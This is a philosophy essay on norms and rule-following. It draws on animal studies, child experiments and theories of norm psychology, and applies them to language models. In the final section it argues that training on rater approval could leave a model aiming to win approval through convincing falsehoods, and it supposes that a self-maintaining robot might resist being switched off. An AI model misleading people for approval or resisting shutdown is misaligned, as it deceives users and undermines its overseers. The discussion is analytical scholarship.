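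Di Paolo also applied Ashby's idea to a robot that steered towards light. When he swapped its left and right sensors, it adapted and found the light again. But its essential variables were the activity levels of its artificial neurons, and the connections between neurons changed when this activity left certain limits. An observer might say that the robot found a new way to pursue its goal, but the standard that drove the change concerned only neural activity, not light. It is therefore risky to infer a machine's standard of error from what it achieves.

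Answering to reasons is harder to reduce to a matter of timescale, because it depends on what kinds of facts can affect a system's response. The thermostat lowers its target whether or not the painter is a good explanation for the open windows. An engineer could add a paint sensor to account for this objection, but the grandmother's objection would need another addition, and so would every later one. A person, however, can consider an objection that nobody foresaw. There may be many degrees between the two, since people can fail to respond to good objections and a machine could respond to a great many. But they still differ in what they can take into account, and watching the thermostat for longer does not remove that difference.

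### How a machine's rules can change

Turing noticed that a learning machine can seem like a contradiction. A machine's rules are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. If they are complete, they already cover everything it will do after it has learned, so they never change. Turing accepted this and answered that the rules that change are less ambitious ones, which have "only an ephemeral validity". He compared this to the Constitution of the United States. Congress passes and repeals ordinary laws while the Constitution that gives it the power to do so stays in force.

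The thermostat's rule "switch off at 20 °C" is like an ordinary law, and the formula that corrects it is like the constitution. Turing proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, partly with reward and punishment signals. The machine would learn most of its rules from its teacher, who might have little idea what was going on inside it.

This solves Turing's puzzle, but it also gives a critic of machines some support. Whatever procedure changes the rules seems to be fixed itself. If a second procedure can change it, then the second one is fixed, and so on until we reach something the designer built in. On this objection, a machine never revises its rules as the guest does, but only carries out a fixed program with changing parts.

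Gilbert Ryle used a regress like Wittgenstein's against the view that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule. A person can consult a rule intelligently or stupidly, so consulting it intelligently would require first consulting another rule, and so on. Jerry Fodor replied in 1975 that the regress stops where it does in a computer. The computer translates its program into a machine language, whose instructions it is built to carry out without needing further ones. Fodor held that an organism follows a rule, even unconsciously, if a representation of the rule is among the causes of its behaviour. A planet does not follow Kepler's laws in this sense, because it contains no representation of them.

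Tanney (2009), in *Ryle's Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, answers that Fodor stops the regress only by giving up rule-following. As a child she put a cup of milk into a cookie mixture when the recipe asked for a tablespoon. The recipe is a rule because people can consult it, misread it and use it to find out what went wrong. A machine cannot use a built-in instruction in any of these ways, because it must act on the instruction unless something breaks. If anyone follows a rule here, Tanney argues, it is the designer, who decided how to interpret the rule and put it into the machine.

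This is a good argument against Fodor's claim that a built-in rule is one the system follows. It also explains why the thermostat's formula is not a rule it follows when it corrects itself. But it does not show that anything with built-in processes cannot follow rules, because human brains have built-in processes too.

### Whether people escape the objection

Tanney would say that people have no highest rule that tells them how to revise the others. As Ryle remarked, people reasoned before Aristotle, just as they played football before anyone wrote a rulebook. On this view, the guest can criticize the custom of waiting without a rule for revising rules. She argues about it as she has learned to argue about other things.

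A defender of the objection can reply that her brain must still work in some particular way, whether or not anyone has written it down. Whether people escape the objection depends on what is supposed to be fixed. If it is the laws of physics, they don't escape, but then the objection applies to everything, including a thermostat. If it is the way the brain learns, they escape only slightly, because school changes how people learn but nobody chooses the mechanisms that make schooling possible.

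The regress does not prove the more serious version of the objection, that people have a standard of error they can never question, like the learning thermostat's 20 °C. Whenever someone revises a standard, she relies on another, but this does not imply that she always relies on the same one, just as everyone's having a mother does not imply that everyone has the same mother. The guest may criticize the rule about waiting because the children are hungry. On another day she may ask whether she gives in to the children too easily, and rely on what she thinks about good manners. Each standard stays in place while she examines the other, as McDowell's sailors stand on one part of the ship while they rebuild another.

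Turing's comparison with the US Constitution supports this better than he may have intended, because the Constitution's amendment procedure is part of the text it can be used to amend. Lawyers disagree about how far this could go, because one clause protects each state's equal vote in the Senate unless the state consents to lose it. But a procedure that is fixed when Congress passes an ordinary law need not be fixed forever. Children do something similar when they agree to change the rules of a game and then argue about how such changes should be agreed.

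Anyone who still believes in a hidden fixed standard has to say what it is. It cannot be survival or pleasure, because the hunger strikers chose against both. Nor can it be doing what one most wants, because whatever the strikers had done, one could have said that they most wanted to do it. A standard that leaves no possibility of error is not a norm. To make an informative claim, a defender of the fixed standard would have to describe it in advance and predict which criticisms people will never accept.

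The argument that people can escape being fixed programs does not exclude machines. Computers store programs in the same memory as the data they work on, so a program can alter the part of itself that makes alterations. What is fixed during one change need not be fixed during the next. That alone would not make the program respond to reasons, because it could alter itself at random or always to serve one target. Anyone with the circuit diagram of the window-counting thermostat can find the rule about three evenings and see that nothing that happens in the house will change it. No one has found a rule like that behind all human standards, but we don't understand the brain well enough to be sure there isn't one.

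## What children and animals show about norms before language

People often revise a rule because someone has given them a reason to, and giving reasons takes language. Some philosophers who think all norms are social believe that having norms at all takes language too. If animals or infants hold one another to norms, that view is too strong. If they don't, anyone who wants to explain social norms such as table manners from biology must also explain how creatures that merely react to one another became creatures that judge one another.

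The social view as a whole could be true on either result, because the reactions that Brandom and Peregrin start from, such as beating an intruder or refusing to cooperate, do not require language. The results could undermine only the stronger claim that creatures must be able to ask one another for reasons for such reactions to count as treating an act as incorrect.

### Monkeys that change their food

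In 2013 Erica van de Waal and colleagues reported an experiment on four groups of wild vervet monkeys in South Africa. They gave each group a box of maize dyed pink and a box dyed blue, and made one of the colours taste bitter. The bitter colour differed between groups, so some groups learned to eat pink maize and others blue. Some months later the researchers put out both colours again without the bitter taste. The groups now included 27 infants who had never tasted the bitter maize, and 26 of them ate the colour their group preferred. Ten males also moved to a group with the opposite preference. Nine switched to the local colour, and the one who didn't had become the highest-ranking male in his new group.

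The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) discusses this experiment as a possible case of animals following a local custom even when it meant giving up food that was easy to get. It also explains why the result may have nothing to do with norms. In informational conformity, a monkey copies its neighbours because what they do is probably sensible, whereas in normative conformity it copies them because of how they would react if it didn't. A male who has learned that coloured maize can be bitter does well to eat what the locals eat, even if none of them cares what he chooses.

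Heyes (2023) says in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* that newcomers' switching colours would be evidence of a norm only if they switched because the residents rewarded them for eating the local colour or punished them for eating the other. The residents would not need to intend this effect, or to think of the local colour as typical of the group.

Researchers studied how a group of zoo chimpanzees treated newcomers. The group's females habitually walked with their arms crossed, which made walking less efficient. Two females joined, and only one took up the habit. Some time later, she seemed better integrated than the other. But a sociable animal might both copy others more and make friends more easily, and a comparison of two animals can't rule this out.

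A study of vervets provides better evidence, though it concerns fighting rather than food. In 2016 Arseneau-Robar and colleagues reported that during pauses in fights between neighbouring groups, females groomed males who had just fought and attacked those who had held back. Males who received either treatment then joined in the fighting more than they usually did. In this case, the reactions of other monkeys seem to explain why the males conform.

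### What makes a regularity normative

*In search of animal normativity* (Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) defines a normative regularity as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community", a definition that fits the fighting vervets. A pattern is socially maintained if individuals keep to it because of how others respond when someone conforms or fails to conform. Responses can be negative, such as attacks or avoidance, or positive, such as grooming, inclusion and higher status. Animals gathering at the only water hole in a dry landscape don't show a normative regularity, because they gather out of thirst and not because of how others respond.

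The definition deliberately includes almost nothing about what goes on in an animal's mind. Psychologists disagree about which mental capacities underlie human norms, so Westra and colleagues think it is too early to require any particular capacity of a chimpanzee. They compare the present debate to an earlier one about whether animals have culture. Sceptics insisted that culture required teaching and imitation, and dismissed cases such as the Japanese macaques that learned from one another to wash potatoes. Research advanced once biologists agreed to look first for socially learned behaviour and investigate the mechanisms afterwards.

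Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), in *Human and nonhuman norms*, test the definition on an awkward case, the marching of Mormon crickets. These crickets sometimes travel in huge swarms, and one that stops is likely to be eaten by those around it. The swarm keeps moving partly because its members eat those that stop, so its marching is a normative regularity under the definition.

Andrews and colleagues accept this. They would rather start with too broad a definition than exclude some of the mechanisms that may lie behind human norms, and they suggest adding narrower categories later, as the evidence comes in. They also distinguish five levels of what they call rule-following:

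- *Emergent regularities.* The pattern arises from simple shared tendencies, as in the crickets, which eat others and avoid being eaten.
- *Implicit representations.* The animal has learned what to do, for example through reward and punishment, without representing a rule.
- *Non-propositional representations.* Something like a map or a plan of movement guides the animal, and feelings tell it when it is going wrong.
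- *Propositional representations.* The animal represents the rule in a form with parts that it can recombine, as a sentence has.
- *Public language.* People state the rule and discuss it.

By Kant's test, the crickets only conform to a rule, and so do animals at the second level. A more serious difficulty is that social maintenance may have little to do with correctness. Gazelles keep up with the herd partly because lions eat stragglers, and crickets keep up with the swarm because other crickets eat stragglers. The definition counts only the crickets' pattern as normative, but the only difference is that the crickets are eaten by members of their own community. Price wars, which were a problem for Mojica's account, also seem to fit this definition, though they set no standard of correctness.

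Biologists can still use the definition to decide what to study. It gives them a reason to find out what happens to a vervet that eats food of the wrong colour, which is a good question that few researchers have asked. But a normative regularity in this sense is still a regularity with a particular kind of cause. To find a social norm, we would need some sign that the animals treat departing from the pattern as wrong.

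### Punishment by bystanders

Many researchers look for evidence of social norms in third-party punishment, in which an individual punishes an act that did not harm it. An animal that attacks whoever takes its own food may only be defending its food. If it also attacks an animal that takes food from a stranger, it seems to object to stealing as such. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers and scientists, including Powell, think that a social norm cannot exist without such punishment. Others make the weaker claim that nothing else would be adequate evidence of one.

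In 2012 Riedl and colleagues tested whether captive chimpanzees punish thefts from others. One chimpanzee could steal food from another while a third, dominant to the thief, watched and could make the thief lose the food. *The emergence of human prosociality* reports that the dominant chimpanzees did not punish the thief, even when the victim was a relative, but did retaliate when their own food was stolen. The article concludes that the rules found in primate groups, such as that subordinates do not take food from dominants, are not binding or general, because fear of retaliation is enough to explain them.

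The experiment shows that these chimpanzees did not punish this kind of theft in this way. Chimpanzees might care more about other offences or show disapproval differently. Westra and colleagues cite reports of third-party punishment in wild or captive chimpanzees, and of high-ranking chimpanzees and pigtailed macaques breaking up fights. Stopping a fight is weaker evidence of a norm than punishing the animal that started it, since a dominant animal may just want peace.

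The clearest cases come from animals with much smaller brains. Cleaner wrasses are reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish, called clients, but they prefer the mucus that protects the client's skin. When a pair works together and the female bites off mucus, the male chases her aggressively. She has not harmed him directly, but the injured client may swim away before he has finished eating.

Social insects punish on a larger scale. Honeybee workers destroy eggs laid by other workers, and workers of some ants and wasps also attack the layer. In the most effective cases, this policing removes about 99% of the eggs that workers lay. Workers of some species also kill surplus queens. In some ants without queens, a worker that tries to rise in rank too early may be marked with a chemical, and low-ranking workers then attack her together. Workers make such attacks whether or not the offender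 has harmed them in particular, and no single strong individual is imposing its will.

If third-party punishment proves that a group has norms, then bees have them and the chimpanzees in Riedl's experiment probably do not. One can accept this result by defining norms as whatever keeps selfish behaviour from breaking up a highly cooperative group. On this view, human morality and the policing of eggs serve the same function by different means. The comparison is useful for studying how cooperation evolves, but it explains only what the policing is for, not whether a worker bee judges that anything is wrong. If she only responds to the smell of an egg, she could police eggs without any normative attitude.

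Punishment by bystanders doesn't seem to be necessary for a norm either. Two friends who take turns paying for dinner have a norm between them, and the one who has paid three times in a row can complain on her own behalf. People also punish strangers less than laboratory games suggest. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) reviews experiments in more natural settings, where Western adults rarely accepted a loss to punish someone for wronging a third party when nobody was watching. People in small societies seldom did so either, unless the offender had seriously harmed them or their relatives. The chimpanzees in Riedl's experiment may therefore be more like people than they first appear.

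### Attacks on infants

Bystanders can also object without punishing. Adult chimpanzees let infants climb over them and take their food. If an adult attacks an infant, the females often protest loudly and sometimes intervene. In 2015 Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues showed captive chimpanzees videos of unfamiliar chimpanzees killing an infant, along with comparison videos of adult males displaying and fighting, chimpanzees hunting a monkey and chimpanzees cracking nuts. The captive chimpanzees looked far longer at the infanticide than at any of the comparison videos.

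Looking time is a weak measure of disapproval, since people also look longer at a magic trick without thinking it breaks a norm. The comparison videos make it less likely that the chimpanzees were responding only to violence, but infanticide is also rarer than the other events and so more surprising. The chimpanzees did not generally become more agitated during the infanticide scenes. The researchers suggested that chimpanzees may notice such violations in any group but react emotionally only within their own, which is possible, though the experiment does not show it.

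The protests of wild female chimpanzees are better evidence, because the females direct them at the attacker. In *Animal Normativity*, Danón (2019) considers what a chimpanzee would have to think to protest this way. On the most demanding model, the chimpanzee would represent a norm, recognize it as legitimate and check the attack against it, but hardly anyone thinks chimpanzees can do this. Danón offers two simpler models. On the first, which she takes from Ginsborg, the chimpanzee is aware that this act is inappropriate but has no general rule in mind. On the second, the chimpanzee has what Danón calls a robust ought-thought, such as "one ought not to hurt an infant", but can't reflect on it as a norm.

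A chimpanzee with only the first capacity can assess what is happening in front of her, but not what ought to happen tomorrow or to have happened yesterday. To have a robust ought-thought, she must represent a situation that doesn't exist and keep it separate from the actual one. Human children begin to do this at about two, when they start to pretend, and some psychologists think great apes can do it too. Danón concludes that the first model is enough to explain the protests.

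The females' behavior may have a simpler explanation than even the first model. A female with young of her own has good reason to drive off a male that attacks infants. Her protest could therefore be self-interested, although most researchers value these protests because they come from bystanders, which is supposed to rule out self-interest. The protests would be better evidence of a norm if females without young protested as much, and if they treated the attacker differently later, when he was no longer a threat. Without such evidence, we can say that chimpanzees are upset by attacks on infants and act to stop them, but not whether they also consider the attacks wrong.

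### Children who correct a puppet

Young infants have no language, so their behavior could show whether humans have norms before they can speak. In a well-known series of experiments, infants watched one puppet help a character up a hill and another push it down, and then tended to reach for the helper. Heyes cites evidence that the brain activity behind this preference is the same as when infants approach or avoid inanimate objects. When laboratories in several countries later repeated the experiment with more than 500 infants, only about half chose the helper, as expected by chance. Even a reliable preference for the helper would not show that infants think the other puppet did wrong.

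The evidence from older children is much stronger. In the main study, by Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), an adult taught two- and three-year-olds a simple new game. After they had played for a while, a puppet asked to join in and made a mistaken move. In the control condition, the puppet made the same move where it was not a mistake. Children of both ages objected, corrected the puppet or tried to teach it more often when the move was a mistake. The three-year-olds did so more explicitly. In studies of this kind, they say things such as "No, it does not go like this!"

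The children lost nothing from the puppet's mistake, so their protests resemble the third-party reactions that researchers look for in chimpanzees. The move was the same in both conditions, so the children can't just have disliked the movement. They objected to it as a move in that game, which most adults would describe as treating an act as incorrect.

But these children could talk. Two-year-olds know a few hundred words and have heard adults say "no" and "not like that" thousands of times, so the experiment doesn't show that children have norms before language. It does show that they can hold others to a rule long before they can justify it. This counts against the more intellectual accounts of norms but is compatible with Brandom's view that people correct one another before they can state their rules. It also fits Sellars's account, on which adults train a child to conform before she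 can think about the rule, and adds that the child starts to train others almost at once.

### Making and changing rules

Children can also create norms that adults have not taught them. In 2014 Göckeritz, Schmidt and Tomasello gave five-year-olds in groups of three a game to work out together over repeated sessions, without telling them how to play. The children found ways round its obstacles and settled on shared methods. When they later introduced the game to newcomers, they often used general language about how one must play, rather than just describing how they had played.

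The five-year-olds had turned a convenient method into a standard. A defender of the social view would like to observe something close to this in the first human groups, but these children already had the word "must". The study shows how new norms can arise among creatures that already have norms, but not how the first norms arose.

In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Piaget studied whether children think rules can be changed. He asked Swiss boys to teach him to play marbles and then to invent a new rule. Many of the younger boys said a new rule could not be a proper one, even if everyone played by it, because the rules came from their fathers, the town authorities or God. Yet these boys often broke the existing rules in play without noticing. From about ten, boys tended to say that players could change a rule if they all agreed.

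More recent work suggests that children understand this earlier. In a 2017 study by Hardecker, Schmidt and Tomasello, five- and seven-year-olds either invented the rules of a game or learned the same rules from an adult. Many five-year-olds already accepted that the players could change the rules by agreement. The difference from Piaget's results may be partly due to method. Piaget asked boys about a game they had inherited from older children, and his questions called for a theory of where rules come from. Children who have just made up a game can know without such a theory that its rules could have been different.

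A child who accepts that agreement can change a rule has a standard for changing rules, and another child can appeal to that standard by saying "you didn't ask us". This is an early form of answering to reasons, and neither the vervets nor the bees show anything like it.

### Four explanations of norm psychology

Psychologists have proposed several explanations of how people come to learn and enforce norms, and disagree about how much of the ability children inherit.

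In 2006 Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed an innate norm system, which Heyes describes in detail. One part of it detects norms from other people's behaviour and works out what they require. Another part stores the norms, makes people want to follow them for their own sake, detects violations and makes people want to punish them. In their account, children learn the content of their society's norms, but the system for learning and enforcing them evolved by natural selection. The evidence is that all societies have norms, that children follow and enforce them early, and that people follow them even when nobody would find out if they didn't, for example by tipping in a restaurant they will never visit again.

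Michael Tomasello derives norms from shared intentionality, the ability to do something together as a "we". If two people are walking together, rather than just side by side, and one turns off without a word, the other can complain. On this view, children first feel obligations to a partner in a joint activity and later extend the "we" to their whole group. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* points out that many social norms have the form "We ought to", which includes the speaker along with everyone else. This would explain why a child applies the rules of a game to both a puppet and herself.

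Heyes thinks that both theories assume that too much is inherited, though Tomasello's inherited ability is not specifically for norms. She divides normative behaviour into compliance, enforcement and commentary. People comply because they have learned what others reward and punish, they enforce by reacting to what others do, and they comment by saying what one ought to do. Compliance and enforcement depend mostly on ways of learning that people share with many animals and use for many other purposes. Commentary depends on what she calls a cognitive gadget, a set of mental skills that children develop by interacting with other people, much as they learn to read. Monsó and Moore (2023) summarize her view in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* as the claim that people internalize patterns of reinforcement and then learn to put them into words.

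Jordan Theriault and colleagues start from the idea that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and that mistaken predictions use extra energy. Other people are hard to predict, but less so when we do what they expect. A dinner guest who grabs the bread before the host begins, for example, is less sure what the others will do next than one who waits. People therefore come to feel drawn to meet one another's expectations, a feeling Theriault and colleagues call a sense of should. Having this feeling doesn't require anything obviously unique to humans.

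### Which results favour which explanation

The most informative results concern the difference between what is common and what is right. In one study that Heyes reviews, researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and gave reasons such as "that's not allowed". In another, adults saw fictional hunting tools called stagnars in many lengths and learned how good each was for hunting. Their idea of a normal stagnar combined the average length with the best length.

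People regularly confuse what their group requires or forbids with what its members usually do, which would be unexpected if they had an innate system for detecting the group's rules. Theriault's account predicts some confusion because people expect what is common. Heyes's does too because, on hers, the same general learning handles both. Defenders of an innate system can reply that treating common behaviour as required was usually a safe mistake for our ancestors. Heyes objects that they would have to specify when it was safe and show that people make the mistake in those conditions.

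Punishment provides weaker evidence. Children from about the age of six, like adults, will give up something of their own to punish an unfair stranger in a laboratory game, and adults do so even if the offender will never know about it. An innate desire to punish would explain this, but people may behave differently when an experimenter is watching. Rats, mice and hamsters will also work for the chance to fight another animal, so people may instead have inherited a readiness to enjoy aggression and learned from others when it is justified.

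Children's protests fit all four explanations, some more easily than others. Theriault's account mainly explains why people conform, and Westra and colleagues note that it treats punishment by third parties as a separate mechanism. One could extend it by saying that children dislike surprises and the puppet's mistake is surprising. The control condition in Rakoczy's study does not exclude this, because a wrong move is more surprising in the middle of a game. An experiment could separate surprise from wrongness by making mistakes common. Suppose most players keep making the same wrong move, and the adult tells the child each time that it is wrong. A child who objects only to surprises should then protest when a new puppet makes the right move, because that move is now the surprising one.

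Tomasello's explanation predicts more specifically that children should protest most when the offender is one of "us". Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello partly confirmed this in 2012. Three-year-olds objected more when a puppet from their own group broke the rules of a game than when an outsider did, but they objected equally to both when the puppet harmed someone. However, children could also learn this difference from adults. Heyes mentions that Western parents looking at picture books with their children refer to fairness more often when explaining why members of their own group deserve help. In her reply to critics, Heyes complains that researchers test whether shared intentionality predicts a result without checking whether a rival theory predicts it too. This complaint also applies to her own theory, since few experiments so far have tested it directly against Tomasello's.

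Heyes proposes comparing what children can do with what they have had a chance to learn. If children judge by norms before they have met enough examples to learn how, they must have inherited the ability. If children who hear more talk about norms develop the ability sooner, learning explains more of it. Schmidt and Rakoczy describe several positions between full inheritance and full learning, and a mixed result would favour one of these. So far the evidence counts against a system devoted entirely to norms, but it doesn't show whether the ability comes from inherited cooperation or culturally learned skills.

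According to Heyes, some animals could have implicit norms, because compliance and enforcement do not require language. Explicit norms do require language, because they require commentary. This distinction reasonably describes the difference between the vervets that attack a male for not fighting and the child who tells a puppet that it is playing wrongly. But a child learns commentary from adults who already use words such as "ought" and "wrong". The first people to comment on one another's behaviour had nobody to learn from, and neither the animal studies nor the child studies show how commentary began.

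## What each account implies about artificial agents

A large language model can state the rule about waiting for the host, apply it to an unusual dinner and apologise for getting it wrong. Whether it also follows the rule depends on what a norm is, so the four accounts lead to different answers.

Engineers make such a model in two stages. They first train a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict the next word or piece of a word in a huge collection of text. They then fine-tune it, partly by asking people to rate its answers and adjusting the weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. *Do LLMs Speak?* (Leighton, 2025) explains a chatbot's good manners by this kind of statistical learning. When a user points out a mistake, the model tends to apologise and correct it because raters preferred such answers.

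Suppose a family owns a robot that runs on a language model and serves dinner. Someone has told it that the family waits for the host, and it keeps the soup in the kitchen until he sits down.

### A machine with nothing at stake

On the self-maintenance account, all the robot's norms are derived, because nothing it does at dinner keeps it in existence. It is no worse off if it serves the soup early. People charge its battery, replace its parts and pay for the computers that run the model.

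Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reach the same verdict about language models in general. They use three conditions for being an autonomous agent:

- *Individuality.* An agent produces itself through its own activity. A language model does not, and its activity does not even affect it directly.
- *Normativity.* An agent generates its own norms or goals, and a language model generates none.
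- *Interactional asymmetry.* An agent starts and sustains its interaction with its surroundings. A language model partly fails this condition, since a chatbot normally waits for someone to write to it.

Barandiaran and Almendros describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", which can take part in purposeful tasks without having purposes of its own. They criticise people who dismiss such systems as simple statistics, because those people tend to overlook how much the systems can change society.

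Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, doubt that any machine could have even the minimal agency of a single cell. They attribute a machine's apparent agency to the people who made it. One of their reasons is that a machine does not produce its own material. Another is that a program is independent of the computer it runs on, while an organism's functions depend on the particular substances it is made of. The claim about substances seems too strong, since people live for decades with heart valves made of carbon. They also point out that organisms come only from earlier organisms, but this cannot be a strict requirement for agency, because the first organisms had no parents. Their first reason is the best, and it is the one that the theory of organizational closure supports.

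In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), the biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't become so. He reasons that organisms can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, while an algorithm's goals come from outside.

A language model's existence does depend on what it does, in that a company will withdraw a model that gives bad answers. But the company is the system that maintains itself here. The model earns money for the company, and the company produces and maintains the model. If companies are self-maintaining systems, as Lewis-Martin thinks, then the model meets Mossio and colleagues' conditions for having a function, much as a heart does. A bad answer would then be a malfunction by the company's norms, but having a function would not make the model an agent, just as it does not make a heart one.

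### Machines that could maintain themselves

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building vulnerable robots, with soft bodies full of sensors, that could register damage and act to stay within the limits of survival.

Whether such a robot would have intrinsic norms depends on where its limits come from. If an engineer programs a robot to return to its charger when the battery falls to 20%, the limit is the engineer's choice, and the robot would work just as well at 19%. But nobody chooses the pressure at which a soft skin tears, just as Barandiaran and Egbert did not choose the point at which their simulated cell would die. Man and Damasio's proposal answers that part of the objection. The robot would still need a workshop to make it a new skin, so its parts would not sustain one another as a cell's do. A group of robots that made and replaced all their own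 parts would be much closer to a cell in this respect. Jaeger's claim that artificial agents won't be proper agents is therefore harder to defend than his claim that they aren't proper agents now. Canguilhem was more careful and limited his claim to machines that cannot construct themselves.

Complete self-maintenance would not be enough to make a robot follow the rule about the host. The robot's intrinsic norm would be to keep itself going, which might give it a reason to resist being switched off but not to hold back the soup. It would differ from the guest in the same way the bacterium does.

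Another reply to the self-maintenance account is that an agent with only derived norms may still be able to follow social ones. The guest did not invent the rule about waiting, and neither did the child who learned it from her parents. If getting a norm from other people disqualified the robot, it would disqualify the child too. A defender of the account can answer that the child connects the rule with things that already matter to her, such as whether people are pleased with her, while nothing matters to the robot. On Mojica's version, which lets the criterion come from a custom, the robot has an adequate norm but lacks the point of view needed to follow it.

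### What training selects

The selection account requires a history, not a living body. It is less clear whether training is a history of the right kind.

In training, a computer compares the network's output with the correct output and works out, for each weight, which small change would reduce the error. Take a network with a single weight, w, which multiplies its input by w. Suppose that w is 0.5, the input is 2 and the correct output is 3. The network's output is 1. If the error is the square of the difference, its slope with respect to w is:

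2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8

The slope is negative, so raising w reduces the error. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9, and the output becomes 1.8. The next step raises w to 1.14 and the output to 2.28.

No rival weights compete in this process, and 0.9 is not a copy of an earlier weight that did well, so the first part of Millikan's definition of a proper function, which concerns copies, doesn't fit. The second part, which concerns the products of a device that already has a function, fits much better. Engineers copy training programs from one another and prefer the ones that have produced good networks. Producing good networks is therefore a proper function of these programs, and a network and its parts derive their functions from it, much as a rat's aversion to soap derives its function from the way rats learn. Leighton mentions that Millikan's followers disagree about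 whether functions that come from design can make a state represent something, as biological functions can. But on Millikan's definition, it is hard to deny that the parts of a trained network have functions of some kind.

It is harder to say what those functions are. Suppose that during fine-tuning raters approve 100 answers, of which 90 are true and 10 are false but convincing. All 100 make similar answers more likely, and they have the raters' approval in common. Chasing a pebble never produced descendants for the hoverfly, but the convincing falsehoods helped shape the model in the same way as the truths. On Millikan's principles, the model's purpose would be to win approval, and telling the truth would be its usual means of doing so.

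The engineers presumably wanted a truthful model. A convincing falsehood would be a failure if the model had only its makers' purposes, but it may be a success if the model's purposes come from its training. So a trained system can have an unexpressed purpose that nobody intended, and in this sense the purpose is its own. Someone who holds that a model has only its makers' purposes can fairly reply that engineers test their models and discard those that mislead people too often, which is also a kind of selection and favours truth. But this selection only works against falsehoods that someone detects.

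On Millikan's account, a trained model's purpose is its own only in the thin sense that a hoverfly's purpose is its own. The purpose sets a standard that the model can fail to meet, but it gives the model no reason to meet it. If a computer error produced the same weights without any training, the resulting model would chat just as well but would have no purposes.

Networks do have one advantage over children as a test of Millikan's theory, since researchers can take them apart to see whether they calculate or look up stored answers. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Early in training, it memorised the sums it was practising. Later it calculated them with a general method that used sines and cosines and also worked for sums it had not trained on. Millikan could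 say that the general method explains the network's later successes, and that a quus-like exception would add nothing to the explanation.

### Replacing a norm

Canguilhem's test is whether a system can establish a new norm when its situation changes. Suppose the host is stuck at the hospital and the children are hungry. A robot running on a current language model may well serve the children and explain why. That would be a sensible exception, like the diabetic guest's, but not yet a new norm.

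Engineers usually stop adjusting a model's weights when they release it, so the robot will carry nothing over from this week to the next unless someone has saved a note for it. The weights do change during training, but the measure of error stays as the engineers set it, so training is learning under a fixed standard, in the terms used for the thermostat.

The best reply is that engineers choose whether a system can change its own standard of error. They already use language models to grade other models' answers, sometimes against written principles, and they could let a model rewrite those principles for its own next round of training. Canguilhem could object that the change would not matter to the model, which, unlike a living thing, seems indifferent to the conditions of its own existence. But this objection relies on the self-maintenance account. Without that account, Canguilhem's test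 is about how widely a system can adapt, and machines can pass it to varying degrees.

### The argument that models show only regularity

Defenders of the social view often deny that language models follow norms at all. *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* (Sambrotta, 2026) sets out and extends the argument of the article named in its title. The argument starts from Brandom's objection to regularism, that a pattern in behaviour cannot determine what is correct. A language model learns which words tend to follow which others. On this view, its output may conform to the norms of reasoning, but the model does not grasp them as norms.

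Sambrotta argues that fine-tuning is not a counterexample, even though people correct the model, because this is the wrong kind of correction. Adults who correct a child treat her as having committed herself to something and as answerable for it, whereas rating a model's answers only changes how probable similar answers are.

The first part of this argument is weaker than the second. Children also learn partly through reward and correction, and a neuroscientist could describe that learning without mentioning norms. If such a description showed that a learner only behaves regularly, without following norms, it would show the same about people. Brandom objected that a record of behaviour does not settle which norm is in force. We can't tell from the fifty dinners whether the guests' rule has an exception after an hour, but that doesn't mean they have no rule. So the argument depends on whether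 a model can be answerable for what it writes.

The argument assumes that meaning involves norms. *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI* (Janović and Babič, 2026) discusses Paul Horwich's theory, on which regular use is enough for meaning. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) uses Brandom's own theory of meaning as a framework for understanding language models and finds similarities between the theory and the way these models work. This suggests that someone can accept Brandom's view of how sentences get their meaning without accepting Sambrotta's verdict.

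The philosopher Jacob Browning made a more practical argument in a 2024 article on the limits of fine-tuning. He argued that saying the right thing takes forethought, which fine-tuning cannot add to a system that only predicts the next word. Newer training methods have weakened his argument more than Sambrotta's. Engineers now train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and Barandiaran and Almendros report that such methods have raised test scores considerably. A model that drafts and compares several replies has something that works like forethought, but it is no more answerable for its reply than a model that answers straight away.

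Sambrotta also suggests that a chatbot's apparent assertions are "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although nobody makes a commitment by them. Sambrotta rejects the proposal that a chatbot speaks for someone else, as a press officer does, because there is usually no identifiable person for it to speak for.

Sometimes, however, a chatbot's statement does commit someone. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a man whose grandmother had died that he could apply for a reduced fare after he had travelled. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay. The chatbot's statement committed the airline, so it was not degenerate in Sambrotta's sense. But the ruling fits the broader claim that the chatbot had not committed itself to anything.

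### The claim that models are partly within the practice

The philosopher Pete Wolfendale argues that a language model's text can be meaningful even if the model is not a full speaker. According to Belshaw's *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, he compares a model's output to a rumour. A rumour comes from many people and may express nobody's intention, but we can still understand it, question it and trace where it came from. Wolfendale also points out that people talk meaningfully about black holes without having observed one, because they rely on experts. A model's output might likewise get some of its content from the community whose language the model has absorbed. He accepts that current models lack beliefs and intentions, and that people differ from models because we can ask people for their reasons and change their minds.

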